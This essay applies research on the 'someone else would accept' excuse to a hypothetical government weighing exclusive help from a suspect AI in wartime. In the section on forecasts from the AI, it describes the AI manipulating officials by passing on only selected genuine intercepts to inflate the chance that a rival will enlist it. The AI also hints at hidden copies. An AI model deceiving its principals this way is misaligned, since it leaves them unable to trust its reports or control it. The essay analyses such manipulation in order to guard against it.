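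Ziegler and colleagues built markets of five buyers and five sellers in which each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccine. Early trades were profitable, but the last ones gave a buyer and seller only €0.20 to share. Trade reached 75.5 per cent of the level expected from people who cared only about money when each person could trade one unit, and 78.3 per cent when each could trade three. In both markets, anyone who held back reduced total trade. In a third market, any trader could take every unit that the others left, and trade reached 99 per cent. There, 83 per cent of people tried to make the €0.20 trades, though only 9 per cent of them would cancel a donation for €0.20 when deciding alone.

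To check whether a few greedy traders had taken over the market, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups of people who all cared moderately about the donations, and told them so. These groups still made 99.8 per cent of the possible trades.

In these experiments, people worked out for themselves that they were replaceable. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) tested the effect of giving people this excuse. In a preregistered study of 2,369 people in Germany, one choice was between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey with far lower emissions. Some participants also read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take it if they didn't. In the preliminary results, this raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points. A similar sentence raised the share choosing a cheaper, more polluting T-shirt by 5.4 points, though that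 result is weaker, and had no clear effect on a choice of apples.

Other people were told the opposite: their seat might stay empty if they didn't fly. This had a larger effect, adding 12.1 points for the flight, 11.5 for the T-shirt and 7.9 for the apples. Since "someone else will take it" and "nobody else will take it" both moved people in the same direction, some of them were probably looking for permission rather than a prediction of what others would do. A's ministers could likewise switch from "B will take the AI" to "it would be a waste not to use it" without noticing that they had changed their argument.

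### Why the findings on norms disagree

If most governments thought it wrong to enlist a suspect AI, the excuse might lose its force. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper by the economists Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, reports that people did not use the excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but tended to use it when there was no such norm. Bartling's earlier summary, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic* (2015), says that people facing a clear norm behaved as if they were thinking only about their own conduct. The final version of the working paper, published under the same title in 2023, is more cautious and says only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

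Ziegler and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. On average, people rated cancelling a €1.50 donation in exchange for €1 as at best "somewhat socially inappropriate". Their ratings were similar after all three markets, so people still disapproved of the trades even in the market where they made nearly every possible one.

Both findings could be right. The norm in the vaccine markets was fairly mild, and people thought it was less bad to cancel a donation in a market than alone. They also watched others trade for several rounds, whereas researchers had mostly studied the excuse outside markets, as Abellan points out in *If I don't buy it, someone else will*. In the third market, any of the four others on the same side could take a trade that a buyer or seller refused, so replacement was almost certain.

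The excuse may also weaken the norm. Danzer and Holzmann found that people who had read the excuse rated the cheaper T-shirt and apples as more acceptable. But it did not clearly change how acceptable they found flying, although the evidence that it affected people's choices was strongest there. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle which explanation matters most. Either way, A shouldn't lower its estimate of *r* much just because other governments say they disapprove of enlisting a suspect AI.

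### From ten euros to a war

Many of these people were students who had an hour or two and could lose a few euros. A's ministers have advisers and weeks to think, and they could lose their country. The higher stakes could make them more careful, particularly because a catastrophe would kill or subjugate their own people too, whereas the students were in no danger from a cancelled vaccine.

A trader who passes up a deal is no worse off when somebody else makes it, but if A refuses exclusive help and its enemy B accepts, B may use the AI against A. Fear of this is a legitimate reason to accept, and the experiments leave it out. Fear can also distort a forecast, because a minister who dreads what B would do with the AI may overestimate the chance that B will enlist it.

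The experiments also give little sign that people inflate the chance of being replaced. But participants were guessing about simple games and were often paid for accuracy. No one will pay A's ministers for estimating *r* correctly, and if A accepts exclusive help, nobody will learn what B would have done.

People do use the argument when the stakes are high. Falk and colleagues cite Boris Johnson, then a British minister, who in 2016 opposed a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He told MPs that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries", and that those countries would have fewer scruples. In A's terms, he was claiming that *r* was close to 1 and that *b* was greater than *a*. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who hid huge losses at the energy company Enron, said that if he had objected, the company would have found someone else. He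 added that this did not excuse him. Doctors who chose which prisoners would die at Auschwitz often said that the killing would have gone on without them. These examples don't show how often the argument changes what people do.

### How to bend the calculation

When A's advisers assessed each possible taker separately, they estimated *r* at 0.59. At that value, refusing exclusive help removed about 6 points of risk, comfortably above the 4-point threshold for refusing. A minister who wants the AI's help can reverse that conclusion by changing any one of three inputs.

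| Input | Careful estimate | Bent estimate | Points that refusal then removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taker nobody has thought of | 0.20 | 0.50, which raises *r* to 0.74 | 3.8 |
| Risk without a partner (*s*) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 3.7 |
| Risk if someone else enlists the AI (*b*) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 3.8 |

None of these changes would look outrageous in a briefing paper. The unknown taker is the easiest to exaggerate, because no intelligence report can rule out a faction nobody has identified. To inflate *s*, the minister can compare everything the AI might do alone over ten years with the risk of enlisting it for a three-month war. Hardly anyone in A's cabinet will object to the suggestion that B is slightly more reckless than A.

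Smaller changes are harder to catch. Setting *r* at 0.65, *s* at 0.07 or *b* at 0.22 alone would leave refusal as the better choice. Making all three changes reduces the effect of refusal to about 3 points, and A accepts. A reviewer who checks each figure separately and finds it reasonable could miss this, so somebody also has to check whether all the doubtful estimates favor the same choice.

The minister can also misdescribe the choice. On these figures, refusal lowers the risk by about 12 points if the AI can work for several factions, but describing its help as exclusive makes the reduction look like only 6. The minister may also argue that refusal is useless because the AI is bound to spread, while also claiming that accepting would keep it from B.

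Another trick is to present silent refusal as the only alternative, when a public refusal that convinced B would remove 10 points. A minister can do this without falsifying any numbers, by leaving public refusal out of the briefing paper.

A may want to overstate *r* to outsiders as well. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked people to judge the carpenters, blacksmiths and tailors who had built a ship together. Across three experiments, people held a worker less responsible when a replacement would have been easier to find. The experiments covered only good outcomes, but if blame works the same way, people would blame A less for a disaster if they believed B had been about to accept.

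### When the forecast comes from the AI

The AI wants A to accept, so it has a motive to exaggerate *r*, and it can do so without lying. In a later experiment, Ziegler and colleagues showed traders real results from an earlier session just before a trade. Some saw a busy session, while others saw a session from a market with tighter limits on trading, in which nobody had tried to make that trade. Those shown the quiet session expected 3.7 fewer of the nine other traders to be active. Among people whose turn it was to make the first offers, those who had seen the quiet session were 26 percentage points less likely to trade.

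The AI could do the same with genuine intercepted messages. If three of B's ministers want its help and five oppose it, the AI can pass on only what the three wrote. A's codebreakers would confirm that the messages were authentic, but A would still be misled about B's cabinet.

How much weight A should give the AI's claim that B is about to accept depends on how often the AI would make that claim if it were false. Before hearing from the AI, the advisers put the chance that B would enlist it at 0.39. Suppose the AI would make the claim 90 per cent of the time if it was true and 60 per cent of the time if it was false. Hearing the claim should then raise the advisers' estimate to 0.49, and *r* to 0.66. Refusal would still remove 5 points. If A believed the AI completely, *r* would be 1 and refusal would seem to remove nothing.

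A can also ask why the AI is still talking to A if B is so keen. The AI might want better terms, it might prefer a partner desperate enough to hand over the command network, or it might have no other offer.

A less obvious danger is that A's staff may ask the AI to help estimate *r*. An AI that can break B's codes would be very useful for predicting what B's cabinet will do. But the AI gains the most from a high *r*, and an analyst might pass on its figure without mentioning the source.

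### Five questions for A's cabinet

*Did A fix the baseline before the offer?* If A forecast B's behaviour last year, a wish for this AI's help can't have shaped that forecast. New evidence may justify changing it, but A should record the reason. If no such forecast exists, A can ask analysts who don't know about the offer to predict B's behaviour, much as Falk and colleagues checked players' guesses against those of observers.

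"Someone else would accept" is more likely to be an excuse when a paper states the marginal risk without the absolute risk. "Refusing removes only 3 points" sounds reassuring, but the same estimate could mean a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe after accepting and 17 per cent after refusing. Seeing those figures makes it much harder to stop looking for a better option.

*Would a lower r change the conclusion?* A's threshold for exclusive help is about 0.73. An ordinary intelligence error would change the answer if r is estimated at 0.80, but probably not if it is estimated at 0.98.

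*Would A accept the argument from B?* A can swap the two names in its own paper and give the new version to officials who haven't seen the original. If they call the argument a pretext for seizing a dangerous weapon, A needs better evidence. A only has to agree that B's evidence would support B's conclusion, even if A dislikes that conclusion.

*Has A tried to lower r?* A government that really regrets B's readiness to accept would try to change it, by sending B the test results, proposing that both refuse, or pressing the AI's owner to lock it down. If A had time to do any of this and did none of it, A is partly responsible for *r*.

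Someone who wants the AI's help shouldn't be the only judge of the answers, which is the reasoning behind Anthropic's rule that its board and trust must approve certain risk reports. Passing all five questions doesn't prove a forecast right, because a clever government may write its papers to pass them. An honest government may also fail the first question because it was caught by surprise.

### An acceptance that passes

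In one version of A's case, the AI's owner holds the only copy, and only A and B have data centres that can run it. A year before the offer, A's defence staff wrote that B would probably enlist such a system if it got the chance. Inspectors from C now report that B has agreed to take the AI next week unless A takes it first. They have examined both governments' plans and found B's controls weaker. B also once kept a suspect system running through a battle after it had failed a test.

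A has sent B the engineers' results and offered to refuse if B does too, but B has rejected the offer. The owner won't lock the system down. A's advisers put *r* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.25, with *a* still at 0.20 and *s* at 0.05. On these figures, A's refusal would raise the risk from 20 to 24 per cent.

The argument holds up well even if the figures are somewhat wrong. Accepting remains the better choice unless *r* is below 0.55. Even if B would be just as careful as A, refusing lowers the risk by less than 1 point, which is too little to justify giving up the help. A's ministers agree that if the inspectors had found A's controls weaker, B would have had the better case for taking the AI. They tell parliament that they are running a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and they give the AI no more access than the inspectors saw in A's plan.

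So the claim that someone else would accept is sound here. It is harder to say whether anyone should run a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe to avoid one of 24 per cent, and A still has strong reason to use the remaining week to look for a way to stop either side from getting the AI.

### An acceptance that fails

In another version, A has no earlier forecast. The ministry that runs the drone factories badly wants new designs, and it wrote down an *r* of 0.80 two days after the offer. Its main evidence is a message from the AI saying that B is close to accepting. The briefing paper says that refusal would remove "only 3 points" and never mentions the 20 per cent.

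An *r* of 0.70 would be enough to reverse the paper's conclusion. Officials who read the paper with the names swapped say that B is plainly looking for a reason to go ahead. Nobody has warned C, though it would take one phone call. The engineers also suspect that the AI has copies elsewhere, in which case accepting its help wouldn't keep it from B.

None of this shows that B would refuse, and the ministry's guess of 0.80 may be correct. But A has no good reason to believe it, and would probably have written the same paper if the true figure were 0.40. A should replace the ministry's figure with an independent estimate before deciding, and refuse if there isn't time to get one.

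### Refusing for the sake of clean hands

Some people refuse even when they think it will change nothing. Among people in the mouse groups who saw no chance that their choice would matter, 17.9 per cent still turned down the €10. In the charity groups, the figure was 17.7 per cent, or three people out of 17. Falk and colleagues interpret this as evidence that these people were following a moral rule, though a few may have misunderstood the game.

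A government's principles can harm other people much more. If A refused in the version where acceptance passes, it would probably lose the war, and everyone, including C's population, would face a 24 per cent risk instead of 20 per cent. Glover's complaint about people who keep their hands clean while others suffer would apply to that refusal. A minister who agrees with Williams may still think that A must not be the one to hand a hostile AI an army. That is a serious moral position, but the minister shouldn't defend it by saying that refusal makes people safer.

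A minister who wants to refuse can bias the same inputs toward refusal by assuming that B would never dare accept, that the AI is harmless without a partner, or that accepting means giving the AI everything it asked for. A's actions after refusing are a useful clue to its motives. A cabinet that cared about the risk would immediately warn C and search for copies of the AI, while one that mainly wanted to avoid blame might just issue a statement and return to fighting the war.

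Refusers may also overrate their influence. Falk and colleagues ran a version of the charity experiment in which the eight members of each group chose one after another and could see what had happened so far. On average, the people who went first thought there was a 31 per cent chance that the other seven would all choose the donation. Of the 17 first movers who chose it, only two, or about 12 per cent, were in groups where the donation was made. But the donation was €120, so even a 12 per cent chance of it was worth about €14 to the charity on average, compared with the €10 each of them gave up.
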